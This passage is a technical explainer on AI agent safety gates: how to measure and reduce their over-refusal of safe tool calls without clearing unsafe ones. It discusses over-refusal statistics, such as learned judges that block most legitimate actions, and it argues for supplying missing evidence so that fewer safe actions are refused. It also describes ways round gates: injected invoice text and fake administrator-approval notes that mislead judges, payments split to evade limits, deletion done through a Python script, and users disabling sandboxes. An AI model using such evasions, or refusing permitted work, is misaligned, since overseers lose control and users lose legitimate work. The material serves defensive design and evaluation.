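# Over-refusal in safety gates for AI agents: how to measure it and reduce it without authorising unsafe actions

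## What a sound safety gate is and why it refuses safe actions

A tool-using AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, running a shell command or paying a bill. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. A program called the harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe coding sessions that run through hundreds of these rounds on the user's machine, with the user's privileges.

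A safety gate is a program that receives each action the agent proposes and decides, before the action runs, whether to clear it (authorise it) or refuse it (stop it). A gate can also escalate an action it has not cleared, passing it to a person or another procedure for a decision. A gate that must never clear an unsafe action has to refuse any action it cannot show to be safe. Some of those actions are safe, and refusing them is called over-refusal.

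The term "over-refusal" first became common for chatbots, where it means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A safety gate over-refuses when it refuses an action that is safe under a written policy.

### The path of one payment

Take a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent can read invoices, look up a supplier and call a payment tool with a payee and an amount. The policy, meaning the exact statement of which actions or sequences of actions are safe, has two rules. The agent may pay only payees on an approved list, and it may never pay out more than 1,000 euros in total on one day. Write *A* for the set of approved payees and *S* for the sum already paid today. A payment of *v* euros to payee *p* is safe exactly when

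*p* ∈ *A* and *S* + *v* ≤ 1,000.

The limit applies to the day's total because an agent can get round a limit on single payments by splitting them. In the trials reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), attacks that split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the policy set no aggregate limit and never succeeded when it did. To enforce a daily total, the gate has to keep a record of payments, because whether a 400-euro payment is safe depends on how much the agent has already paid that day.

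Suppose the agent reads a paper supplier's invoice and proposes to pay 150 euros. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for such calls, written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also express and check mathematical proofs. The host program intercepts the call before it reaches the tool and treats it as untrusted data. An adapter takes a snapshot of the authoritative records (here the payee list and the day's payments), validates the arguments and derives the facts that the policy needs. Text inside tool outputs never counts as such a fact, so an invoice line saying "the finance director has approved this supplier" does not affect the gate's decision.

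The gate then evaluates its rules, which in LeanGuard are of three kinds. A permit places an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks the action. LeanGuard clears a call only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies and the evaluation produces no errors. It records the cleared call before passing it to the payment tool, so that the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while the outcome of the first attempt is still unknown. If the gate refuses a call, the tool receives nothing and the agent gets a denial, with or without a reason.

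### Sound, complete, fail-closed

A sound gate never clears an action that breaks the policy, provided its stated assumptions hold. A complete gate clears every action the policy allows. A false clear, in which the gate clears an unsafe action, is a failure of soundness, while over-refusal is a failure of completeness. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a property closely related to completeness called transparency, which means that the gate never blocks or alters any part of a stream of proposals that complies with the policy throughout.

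A gate can easily have one property without the other. It is complete if it clears every action, and it is sound if it refuses every action, since no money leaves the account. Ray explains more generally that a refusal has no external effect, so it cannot turn a history that obeys the policy into one that breaks it. This holds for policies that only forbid things. A refusal can break a policy that imposes a duty, such as "pay every invoice by its due date". Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls a verifier that refuses everything "trivially safe but useless". A report that no unsafe action got through is therefore not enough to show that a gate is useful, because a gate that refuses everything would get the same result.

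Between the two extremes, a sound gate needs a rule for cases where it lacks the evidence to decide. A fail-closed gate refuses whenever evidence is missing, a check hits an error or time runs out. This idea is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes denial by default, with permission as the exception, among its design principles.

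A gate can authorise an unsafe action if it treats missing evidence as a negative answer. For example, a rule might require that the payee not appear on a fraud list. If the list fails to load and the program treats it as empty, the program will find no match, which satisfies the rule, and authorise the payment. LeanGuard avoids this by keeping an evaluation error distinct from the answer "false" and refusing on any error. Althoubi's own checker, which tests shell commands for validity before they run, instead admits a command when it cannot extract the program's list of options from the help text. This avoids refusing valid commands, but it is one reason why the checker is not sound, since it catches 95.8% of invalid commands rather than all of them. Althoubi designed it for agents that make mistakes, in a setting without attackers, where that may be a reasonable trade-off.

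### Three payments

By ten in the morning, the bank has confirmed payments of 600 euros. The agent proposes the 150-euro payment to the paper supplier, who is on the approved list, which would bring the total to 750 euros. The gate can show that the payment is safe and clears it, and the bank confirms it.

Next the agent proposes paying the same supplier 400 euros. That would bring the total to 1,150 euros, so the gate can show that the payment is unsafe. It refuses the payment, which the policy does not allow, so no safe action is lost.

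Then the agent proposes paying an approved cleaning firm 200 euros, which would bring the total to 950. The gate clears the payment, but the connection to the bank drops before any confirmation arrives. The bank never received the order, so the true total is still 750. The agent now proposes paying the paper supplier 100 euros. This is safe because it would bring the true total to only 850. But the gate's records are the same whether or not the 200 euros left the account, so the new total could be 850 or 1,050 as far as the gate can tell. With the same evidence, its rule gives the same answer in both cases, and clearing the payment would be a false clear if the total were 1,050. A sound gate therefore has to refuse, which is an over-refusal here because the payment is safe.

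The same reasoning works for any amount. Let *L* be the lowest and *U* the highest total that the evidence leaves open. For an approved payee the gate can show a payment of *v* safe when *U* + *v* ≤ 1,000, and unsafe when *L* + *v* > 1,000. Whenever

*L* + *v* ≤ 1,000 < *U* + *v*

it can show neither. With *L* at 750 and *U* at 950, every payment above 50 euros and up to 250 euros falls into the gap. One dropped connection has put most ordinary invoices out of reach until someone finds out what the bank did.

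Existing gates behave this way. LeanGuard keeps the reservation, and any quota it consumed, for an operation whose outcome is unknown. The monitor in *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language with a verified core, deducts from the quota before the tool runs and restores nothing even when the tool reports failure. This is right for a rule such as "at most one attempt to send this report", but for a limit on money actually paid it would add refusals that soundness does not require, because a confirmed failure proves that no money was paid.

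A sound gate can also refuse a safe action because the question is too hard to decide, even when no evidence is missing. For example, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one.

### What the guarantee rests on

A gate's soundness is relative to a policy and a set of assumptions. Sankar and colleagues prove that whenever LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. To conclude that the agent cannot cause a forbidden change, they must also assume that the gate's observations reflect the real environment and that every consequential call passes through the gate. They also state that the guarantee is relative to the policy as reviewed. An invoice gate needs all of these conditions and a correct account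 of what its tools do.

A sound gate enforces only the rules written in its policy. Neither rule in the example forbids paying the same invoice twice, so if the agent does this within the daily limit, the gate clears both payments and is still sound. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show a similar gap in a policy meant to let an agent send one person the public summary of a private report. Without a rule about where the text must come from, the agent may send her unrelated public material instead.

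A policy can also permit less than a task requires. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with permissions that let the agent read records but not change anything. The share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because the tasks needed changes that the policy barred. In the telecom tasks, which rarely need changes, the share barely moved (75.1% without the gate and 75.3% with it). Refusing the changes was correct under the installed policy, so these refusals are not over-refusals in the strict sense. The user's task fails either way, but anyone measuring a gate must separate the two cases because a bad policy and a weak gate need different fixes.

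The gate also depends on a model of what each tool does. If the payment tool adds a three-euro transfer fee that the model omits, a payment that should reach exactly 1,000 euros reaches 1,003. Some tools cannot be usefully modelled; a general shell command, for example, can do almost anything. LeanGuard refuses calls to tools it cannot model, and these made up 13% of the calls it stopped in the DTap attack episodes. Matching the text of a command is a poor substitute for modelling its effect. Among 290 public reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues found 52 in which a filter checked the command's text but missed its effect. For instance, a filter that blocks the usual delete command still lets an agent delete the same file from a Python script.

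The evidence also has to be true. If a fraudster gets a name onto the approved list, the gate will clear payments to it while applying its rule correctly. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues make the same point about a compromised address directory. Evidence of human consent is especially prone to error because a person or program has to turn a conversation into a record marked "confirmed". In LeanGuard's experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen, and an audit found that it had sometimes generated incorrect confirmations.

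Finally, every action has to pass through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment and assumes that the monitored channels are the only way out. It also requires the trusted part of the system to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to validate. An agent with a browser logged in to the company's bank can make payments without the payment tool, and no proof about the gate covers those payments. The gate can also get the total wrong if it checks two payments at the same instant. With 750 euros already paid, two payments of 200 euros would each appear to bring the total to 950, but together they bring it to 1,150. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore requires a harness that issues calls in parallel to present them to the monitor one at a time.

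Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes it as a guarantee about authorisation, not the model's behaviour, so the model may still suggest an unsafe action in text. Attacks whose harm lay in the agent's written reply succeeded in 30.2% of LeanGuard's customer-service and travel episodes with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

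### How a learned judge differs

Many deployed safeguards are not sound gates and are not presented as such. Some are learned judges, which are trained models that estimate whether an action is safe and can block safe actions or allow unsafe ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a judge built for the company's coding agent and run on the model Sonnet 4.6. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, first gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a set of 52 real actions that overstepped what the user had authorised, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The sample is small, but a rise is to be expected because the second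 check covers only actions the filter has flagged, so it can allow some of those but cannot block any others.

The trade is built into the method. A judge of this type produces a score, and the builder picks a threshold above which the action is blocked. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe actions and stops more safe ones. Ray applies a classical result on statistical tests, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that for given information each miss rate has a least achievable rate of false blocks, and that no cleverer rule or combination of judges working from the same information can go below it. (The result concerns a single decision. It leaves out the way a refusal changes what the agent tries next.)

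A gate that misses almost no unsafe actions can block most safe ones. Ray scored 132 short instructions, 97 legitimate and 35 malicious, with 23 different judges. With a target of at most 10% misses, the open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. With a target of 5%, the calibration procedure set every judge to block everything. This result reflects the sample size as much as the judges, because calibration used half of the 35 malicious instructions, which is too few to certify a 5% miss rate for any judge.

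Running agents show the same pattern. In 949 episodes per condition, Ray's strictest judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it stopped 78% of calls and lowered task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge stopped 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of episodes, which was not a statistically significant drop from 4.7%.

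Claims in the text that judges read can also mislead them. When Ray added a short note claiming an administrator's prior approval, misses rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. A gate that computes *S* + *v* from the bank's records gives the same answer whatever is written on the invoice. But fixed rules alone do not make a gate sound, as the command filters in Zhong and colleagues' reports show.

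A sound gate has no threshold that trades false clears against over-refusals. While its assumptions hold, it never clears an unsafe action, and its builder reduces over-refusal by supplying whatever the proof lacked. In the invoice example, that could mean querying the bank about the missing 200 euros. This works only if somebody can state the policy exactly and check it against evidence, as with sums and payee lists. A rule such as "never email personal data to an outsider" depends on what a text means, and Ray treats that as a question only a fallible judge can answer.

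### What over-refusal costs

Althoubi regards the refusal of a valid action as recoverable, unlike silent damage. That is usually right for a single refusal, because the agent can try another way or wait. But refusals accumulate as an agent takes more actions. Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent and calls in a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and if nobody is available, it ends the process. At the fast filter's refusal rate of 8.5%, a session of 300 harmless actions would produce about 25 refusals, so auto mode would stop it before it finished. At 0.4%, the session would produce about one.

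Escalation shifts the burden to people, who have to approve each safe action the gate passes to them. People who keep approving requests stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of the 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully. An unsafe payment that the gate escalates arrives in the same queue and looks much like the safe requests.

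Users can also remove the gate. Claude Code has a setting that turns off all permission prompts, which Anthropic lists as one way users escape approval fatigue but calls unsafe in most situations. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes, which confine an agent's commands to a limited set of files, blocked legitimate test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users disabled the sandbox altogether. Complete mediation then fails, and anything proved about the gate no longer applies to what the agent does.

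## How low over-refusal can go

A sound gate does not have to refuse safe actions. If its total and payee list are accurate, the payment gate described above can clear every payment that the policy allows and no others. A gate cannot be this exact under some kinds of policy, and it usually cannot when the agent submits a whole program instead of a single action.

### Policies that allow a complete gate

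Ray proves exactly which policies a gate can enforce without blocking anything they permit. He treats a policy as a set of permitted histories. A history is the sequence of actions that have taken effect, and it may be infinite. A finite history is bad if no permitted history begins with it, and good otherwise. A policy is a safety property if every history that breaks it begins with a bad finite history. Each violation then happens at a definite step, and no later action can undo it. The payment policy is a safety property because the agent breaks it as soon as it pays an unapproved payee or takes the day's total past 1,000 euros.

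By Ray's theorem, a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property that permits at least one history and the gate's automaton can recognise the good histories. The automaton is a program that reads actions one at a time, and its memory is limited to a few stored values and some counters, such as one for each payee and day. If the builder may use any program, the condition on the automaton becomes that the good histories are decidable, meaning that some program can determine in finite time whether any given finite history is good.

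Half of the proof describes how to build the gate. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and checks whether each proposed action would keep the history good. If so, it clears the action and advances the automaton. If not, it refuses the action and leaves the automaton where it was, since a refused action has no effect. The history therefore stays good at every step, and because breaking a safety property always involves a bad history, the agent never breaks the property. The gate refuses nothing else, so it is also complete, and it still clears safe actions proposed after a refusal. For the payment policy, the automaton only has to store the day's total and apply the two rules.

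For the converse, suppose a policy is not a safety property. Then some forbidden history *x* has no bad beginning, so every finite beginning of *x* is also the beginning of a permitted history. Let an agent propose the actions of *x* one by one. At each step, the gate has the same record as it would if the agent were following a permitted history that agrees with *x* up to and including the proposed action. A transparent gate must clear the action in the permitted case, so it also clears it here, because the record is the same. It therefore clears all of *x* and is not sound. Ray gets the recogniser for good histories by running the gate on a finite history and checking whether it clears every action.

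Ray's example of a policy that fails the test is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A confirmation can always come later, so no finite history violates the policy. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive and the money is gone. If it refuses, it blocks an agent that would have paid and then confirmed. A mechanism that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would enforce the policy, but a gate has to allow or refuse the action before it runs. Ray shows that neither choosing at random nor replacing the proposed action with a different one solves this problem.

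A builder can often rewrite such a rule as a safety property. For example, "No payment without an earlier confirmation" qualifies because a payment made before confirmation breaks it at once. But the new rule forbids some histories that the old one allowed, so the agent may still lose some useful work, and any such loss now comes from the policy rather than the gate.

Ray also assumes that the gate receives correct answers to a fixed list of factual questions about each action. The payment gate lost one of these answers when its connection to the bank dropped.

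### Judging a program before it runs

Many agents act by writing code, so a gate may have to decide whether to let a whole program run. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that a mechanism that accepts or rejects each program in finite time before running it can enforce a policy if and only if compliance with that policy is decidable. Most interesting rules about what a program does are undecidable.

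Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out the consequences for a gate that reads an agent's programs. His rulebook is a finite set of rules in which every verdict comes with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. For instance, a certificate that a program performs a forbidden operation can be the number of steps after which it does so, because anyone can run the program for that long and check. A certificate can have any finite length, and there is no limit on the time spent looking for one.

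The difficulty comes from programs that run a computation internally and perform a forbidden operation only if that computation finishes. Such a program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a certificate of its safety would also certify that the computation never ends. No rulebook can supply such certificates for every endless computation. If one could, a procedure could run any computation while searching for a certificate, and it would eventually either see the computation finish or find proof that it never will. That would solve the halting problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Turing proved unsolvable.

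A rulebook can cover every unsafe program, because watching the program run for long enough exposes the violation. But no sound rulebook can cover every safe program, so a sound gate that judges arbitrary programs must over-refuse. For some other rules, no sound rulebook can cover every violation either. One example is the rule that a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it receives.

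Pérez-Acle describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. Computers have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no practical test run would reveal a problem, but a sound gate has to refuse the program until someone proves the conjecture.

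A sound rulebook misses infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, a builder could close every gap by listing them, which no sound rulebook allows. Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a missed program. Given a rulebook whose checker is *n* bits long, he builds a program that contains its own code, searches for a certificate that the checker would accept as proof of the program's safety, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Such a certificate would make the program unsafe, so a sound checker accepts none. The search therefore never ends and the program never performs the operation, which makes it safe but uncertified. Its length is *n* bits plus a constant. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the rest of the program took up between 938 and 949 characters. Adding a rule for the missed program does not close the gap, because the longer rulebook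 has a missed program of its own.

Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result about certifying whole agents. For any method that never certifies an unsafe agent, they construct a safe agent that the method never certifies either. This agent requests the same harmless program at every step.

### What a time limit costs

In practice, harnesses stop programs that run too long. If every program stops after *T* steps, only violations within those steps matter, and the gate can check for them by running the program in an isolated environment for *T* steps. Every program then gets the right verdict, provided the test run receives the same data as the real run. This is hard to arrange for a program that reads a live mailbox.

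Pérez-Acle proves that a checker cannot reach the right verdict faster for every program by analysing the code. His counterexample is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden operation if the checker clears it and does nothing if the checker refuses it. Any verdict that arrives well before the time limit is therefore wrong, either as a false clear or as an over-refusal. Assuming that one program can simulate another with only a constant-factor slowdown, a checker that is right about every program must take at least *T*/*c* steps on this one, where the constant *c* depends on the checker. The program can be very short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

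He ran this construction against eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full limit was right every time. The others, including one that simulated half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

Finite memory does not help much either. A program with *m* bits of state must repeat itself after at most 2^*m* steps, so a gate could in principle determine whether it is safe by monitoring it for that long. With only 100 bits of state, that is about 10³⁰ steps. Franco and Gershenson likewise find that safety becomes decidable for agents with bounded context, values and running time, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving it in general.

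These bounds apply to checkers that classify every program correctly. A sound gate can be much faster if it refuses any program it cannot settle quickly. Over-refusal then depends partly on how much computing time the builder allows, and a full test run in a sandbox lets the gate approve every safe program that finishes within the limit.

### What the evidence allows for a single call

Undecidability can also affect a single tool call. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) studies agents that must attach a proof to every call. Each proof must establish a condition that the paper names the call's obligation. The obligation holds if, from every state of the world consistent with the available information, the call has at least one possible outcome and every possible outcome keeps the agreed constraints. A model of the tool determines which outcomes are possible.

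Their Proposition A.1 shows that no safe gate can clear a call that fails this condition. If the obligation fails, the call might break a constraint in some state that the gate cannot rule out (or the model gives it no outcome there), so a safe gate has to refuse it. The most permissive safe gate is therefore the one that clears a call exactly when its obligation holds, but it may be impossible to build. If the obligations are undecidable, every safe gate that always reaches a decision refuses some call whose obligation holds, because a gate that cleared all such calls would decide the obligations.

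The proposition helps sort over-refusals by cause. After the bank connection dropped, the gate refused the safe 100-euro payment. The payment did not meet its obligation, so any sound gate with the same evidence would also have refused it, regardless of computing power. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the obligation becomes easier to meet when the gate has more information or a more precise model of the tool.

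Other refusals happen because a rule is stricter than it needs to be. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a three-night trip with a 2,000-euro budget. Capping each night at 600 euros keeps the trip within budget, because three nights then cost at most 1,800 euros. But the cap also refuses a first night at 900 euros when the agent plans to book the other two at 500 each, for a total of 1,900. Checking the budget here is decidable and needs no unknown information, so a gate that added up the bookings would allow all three nights and be just as sound.

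### How often the obstruction appears

The impossibility theorems show that each gate fails on at least one program, but not how often agents write such programs. Pérez-Acle looked for them by generating 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with one forbidden instruction, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and half of those executed the forbidden instruction within about six steps.

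He then tried a crude test that runs a program for a fixed number of steps and permits it if nothing forbidden has happened. The table gives its results on the longest programs, except in the last two rows, which cover all lengths.

| Steps watched | Unsafe programs wrongly permitted |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 64 | 2 programs in the whole sample |
| 128 or more | none |

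He concludes that a program can always be written to defeat a particular test, but that random programs rarely delay their violations for long. The errors in the table are false clears, so they do not measure over-refusal. A test that permits whatever it has not caught is unsound however long it runs. In a different experiment, closer to the builder's question, Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions and applied methods that give a verdict only when finite evidence supports it and otherwise abstain. These methods certified 98.2% of the programs for safety and were never wrong. For the rule about secrets, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose true status he could establish.

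Longer test runs do not remove every over-refusal. On the random programs, the time-limited test for secrecy wrongly forbade between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, at every time limit tested from 64 to 4,096 steps. At the longer limits, each wrongly forbidden program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds. Wherever the test stops, one output is longer than the other, and the difference looks like a leak.

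Random strings of instructions poorly represent the scripts that coding agents write, and Pérez-Acle warns that a different mix of programs would give different rates. An agent that has read a malicious web page may also submit code designed to fool the gate. This matters less than it might seem for a sound gate, because the safe programs in the proofs, such as the one that searches forever for its own certificate, do no useful work, so a user loses nothing when the gate refuses them.

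Crude checks are probably the larger source of loss. Pérez-Acle measured this loss on small machines with three to five states, for which an exact answer can always be computed. The simplest sound check clears a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. It cleared 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. Undecidability caused none of these refusals, and a better check would avoid all of them.

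### A set that is large enough

Since completeness is out of reach for general programs, Pérez-Acle proposes a weaker target. Let *P* be the set of all safe programs and *O* the set of programs that the gate is obliged to admit. The gate needs a set *A* of programs to clear such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

The right-hand inclusion is soundness, and the left-hand one means the gate never refuses a program it must admit. *A* may also contain other safe programs, but it doesn't have to. A gate that always reaches a decision can meet this target exactly when some decidable set *A* fits between *O* and *P*. If the gate may leave a program waiting forever, it is enough that some procedure eventually confirms every member of *A* and nothing else.

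In his own, deliberately trivial example, *O* contains the programs that load a number and return it, which a checker can recognise from their text. A more useful example is the Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the kernel. It admits only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

A builder might define *O* by the work the agent has to do, for example as "scripts made from these twenty templates, with file names from this folder". This set is decidable, and the builder can prove each template safe in advance. If *O* contains every safe program the agent actually proposes, the gate refuses none of them, although it is still incomplete over safe programs in general. *O* could not be "every safe Python script", because *A* would then have to equal *P*. Making a few programs optional does not necessarily help. Pérez-Acle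 describes a case where each program has a mandatory and an optional version, and no suitable *A* exists because the mandatory versions still cover every safe program.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to know the agent's work well enough to write *O* down. An agent that meets an unfamiliar task may propose a safe program outside *O*, and the inclusion does not cover that case.

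### Programs and calls

Ray's theorem and Pérez-Acle's can both hold for the same rule because they concern different questions. For example, Hamlen and colleagues use a rule that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, where the boot code is stored. A gate can decide whether to allow a proposed write by comparing its address with 512. But to decide in advance whether a program will ever make such a write, the gate would have to predict everything the program might do. A gate for this rule can therefore be sound and complete if it checks each write, but not if it checks the program before it starts.

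Most tool calls resemble the single write. A payment call names a payee and an amount, and the gate can check it with one lookup and one addition. Ray identifies a family of such rules, including spending caps and bans on sending anything after a user revokes access, that is also simple enough for software to analyse the policy itself. So undecidability rarely prevents a low rate of over-refusal for an agent that books, pays and files through well-defined tools.

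The advantage disappears when an argument of the call is itself a program. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent restricted to a list of approved tools, one of which is an interpreter that runs any code it receives. The agent can still pass the interpreter a dangerous program as data, and no algorithm can always predict whether it will. So even when a gate knows every argument of a call that runs a Python script, it still has to predict what a whole program will do. A rule such as "merge a patch only if the software behaves as before" has the same problem, because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

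A builder can respond by having the gate check each file write and network connection as the script makes it. Each is a single action with known arguments, so the gate no longer has to predict anything. But it has to intercept all of them, and it cannot enforce a rule that compares several possible runs, such as the one about secrets. Refusals also become more disruptive. If the gate stops a script at its fortieth write, the first thirty-nine have already changed the disk, and the agent has to undo those changes or finish the job another way.

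## Defining the clear rate and the over-refusal rate

An over-refusal figure is the number of wrong refusals divided by some larger number. Two evaluations of the same gate can report very different figures because they use different denominators. To compute the figure, an evaluator has to label each proposed action safe or unsafe under the policy and record what the gate did with it, which gives six counts.

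| | Cleared | Refused | Escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Unsafe | *d* | *e* | *f* |

Let *N* be the total of all six. A sound gate has *d* = 0, and a complete gate has *b* = *c* = 0.

The labels depend on which earlier actions the gate being tested has cleared, so an evaluator cannot label a list of proposals once and reuse the labels for every gate. Suppose the agent has already paid out 600 euros of its 1,000-euro daily limit and proposes payments of 300 and then 200 euros to an approved supplier. If the gate clears the 300 euros, the total reaches 900 and the 200-euro payment is unsafe because it would exceed the limit. If the gate wrongly refuses the 300 euros, the 200-euro payment is safe because it brings the total only to 800. The same two proposals therefore contain one safe action under the first gate and two under the second.

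### One thousand proposals

Suppose a sound gate that never escalates receives 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are safe and 50 unsafe. It clears 760 and refuses 240. Because the gate is sound, all 760 cleared actions are safe, so *a* = 760 and *d* = 0. The 240 refusals therefore consist of the other 190 safe actions and all 50 unsafe ones, so *b* = 190 and *e* = 50.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
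| Clear rate | *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) | 760 / 950 = 80% |
| Over-refusal rate | *b* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) | 190 / 950 = 20% |
| Traffic clear rate | (*a* + *d*) / *N* | 760 / 1,000 = 76% |
| False-clear rate | *d* / (*d* + *e* + *f*) | 0 / 50 = 0% |
| Refusal precision | *e* / (*b* + *e*) | 50 / 240 = 20.8% |

Refusal precision is the share of refusals that stopped something unsafe. The clear rate and the over-refusal rate add up to 100% here only because the gate escalates nothing.

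An evaluator who accepts the soundness proof has to label only the 240 refusals, since the proof shows that the cleared actions are safe. Without a proof, finding no false clears among 50 unsafe actions would be weak evidence that the gate never clears an unsafe action.

### When the share of unsafe actions changes

Now suppose the agent proposes more or fewer unsafe actions, while the gate still clears 80% of the safe ones and refuses all the unsafe ones.

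| Unsafe per 1,000 | Cleared | Refused | Clear rate | Traffic clear rate | Refusal precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 796 | 204 | 80% | 79.6% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 760 | 240 | 80% | 76% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 640 | 360 | 80% | 64% | 55.6% |
| 800 | 160 | 840 | 80% | 16% | 95.2% |

If *u* is the unsafe share and *r* the over-refusal rate, a sound gate that never escalates has a traffic clear rate of (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*) and a refusal precision of

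*u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*r*).

Refusal precision moves most. If the agent becomes better behaved, its gate's refusal precision falls even though the gate is the same.

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of unsafe actions than ordinary work does, which makes refusal precision look high. Althoubi reports a precision of 97.5% for his shell-command checker on a test set where 80% of the commands are invalid. The checker catches 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flags 10.0% of the valid ones. If only 5% of commands were invalid, the same two rates would give a precision of about a third.

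The clear rate depends on which safe actions the agent proposes, but not on *u*. If an agent moves from looking up invoices to paying them, its clear rate can drop sharply even under the same gate and policy.

### What each denominator hides

The clear rate and the over-refusal rate leave out unsafe actions, so a gate that clears everything gets a perfect score on both. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) therefore pairs a safety rate, the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stops or pauses, with a usability rate, the share of safe scenarios that it carries out without an unnecessary pause. When GPT-4o had only a prompt instruction to be careful, it stopped in 83.3% of 120 hazardous scenarios but carried out only one of the 24 safe ones. With checks in the software that runs the tools, it stopped in 90.0% of the hazardous scenarios and carried out 22 of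 the safe ones.

The prompted model's results also show that refusal precision can be misleading, because it can be fairly high even when a system refuses almost every safe request. The model stopped in 100 hazardous scenarios and did not carry out 23 safe ones. If all 23 count as refusals, its refusal precision is 100 / 123, or 81%. Refusal precision is still useful to whoever reads the refusals, because it gives the chance that a given refusal stopped a real hazard.

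The traffic clear rate needs no labels, so an operator can read it straight from the gate's log, but correct and wrong refusals lower it equally. Ray's strictest judge stopped 78% of calls, and its traffic clear rate of 22% doesn't show how many of the stopped calls were safe. For a sound gate, the clear rate equals the traffic clear rate divided by 1 − *u*, so the traffic clear rate is a lower bound on the clear rate. If the log shows a traffic clear rate of 76% and the operator is confident that at most 10% of proposals are unsafe, the clear rate lies between 76% and 84.4%.

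Safety figures are also calculated with different denominators. The false-clear rate divides by all unsafe proposals, while many evaluations divide by the actions that went through. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. They tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work. Without the gate, 234 of the agent's 353 changes to airline bookings (66.3%) broke the rules in a separate hand-written set, compared with 3 of 116 (2.6%) with the gate. The 2.6% excludes the 226 attempts that the gate refused. A gate could therefore reach 0% by this measure if it cleared one safe change and refused everything else. Yu and colleagues address this by also reporting the share of simulations that completed the task without a violation, which rose from 32.4% to 47.6%.

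Measures that divide by all proposals can make a gate look worse than it is. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that check whether data has changed between an agent's read and its database write. In 1,600 trials per guard, the only change was to unrelated data or to something that did not affect the action's safety. A guard that blocked on any change anywhere refused all of these writes, one that compared the record's version number refused 80%, and one that rechecked the actual safety conditions refused none. The last guard's "safe completion" was still only 74.4%, because that figure also divides by trials in which the write had become unsafe. The figure also includes some credit for valid outcomes that another program produced.

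### From actions to tasks

A user cares whether the task gets done, and a task usually takes many actions. If a gate wrongly refuses each safe action with probability *r*, independently of the others, a task of *n* safe actions meets at least one wrong refusal with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

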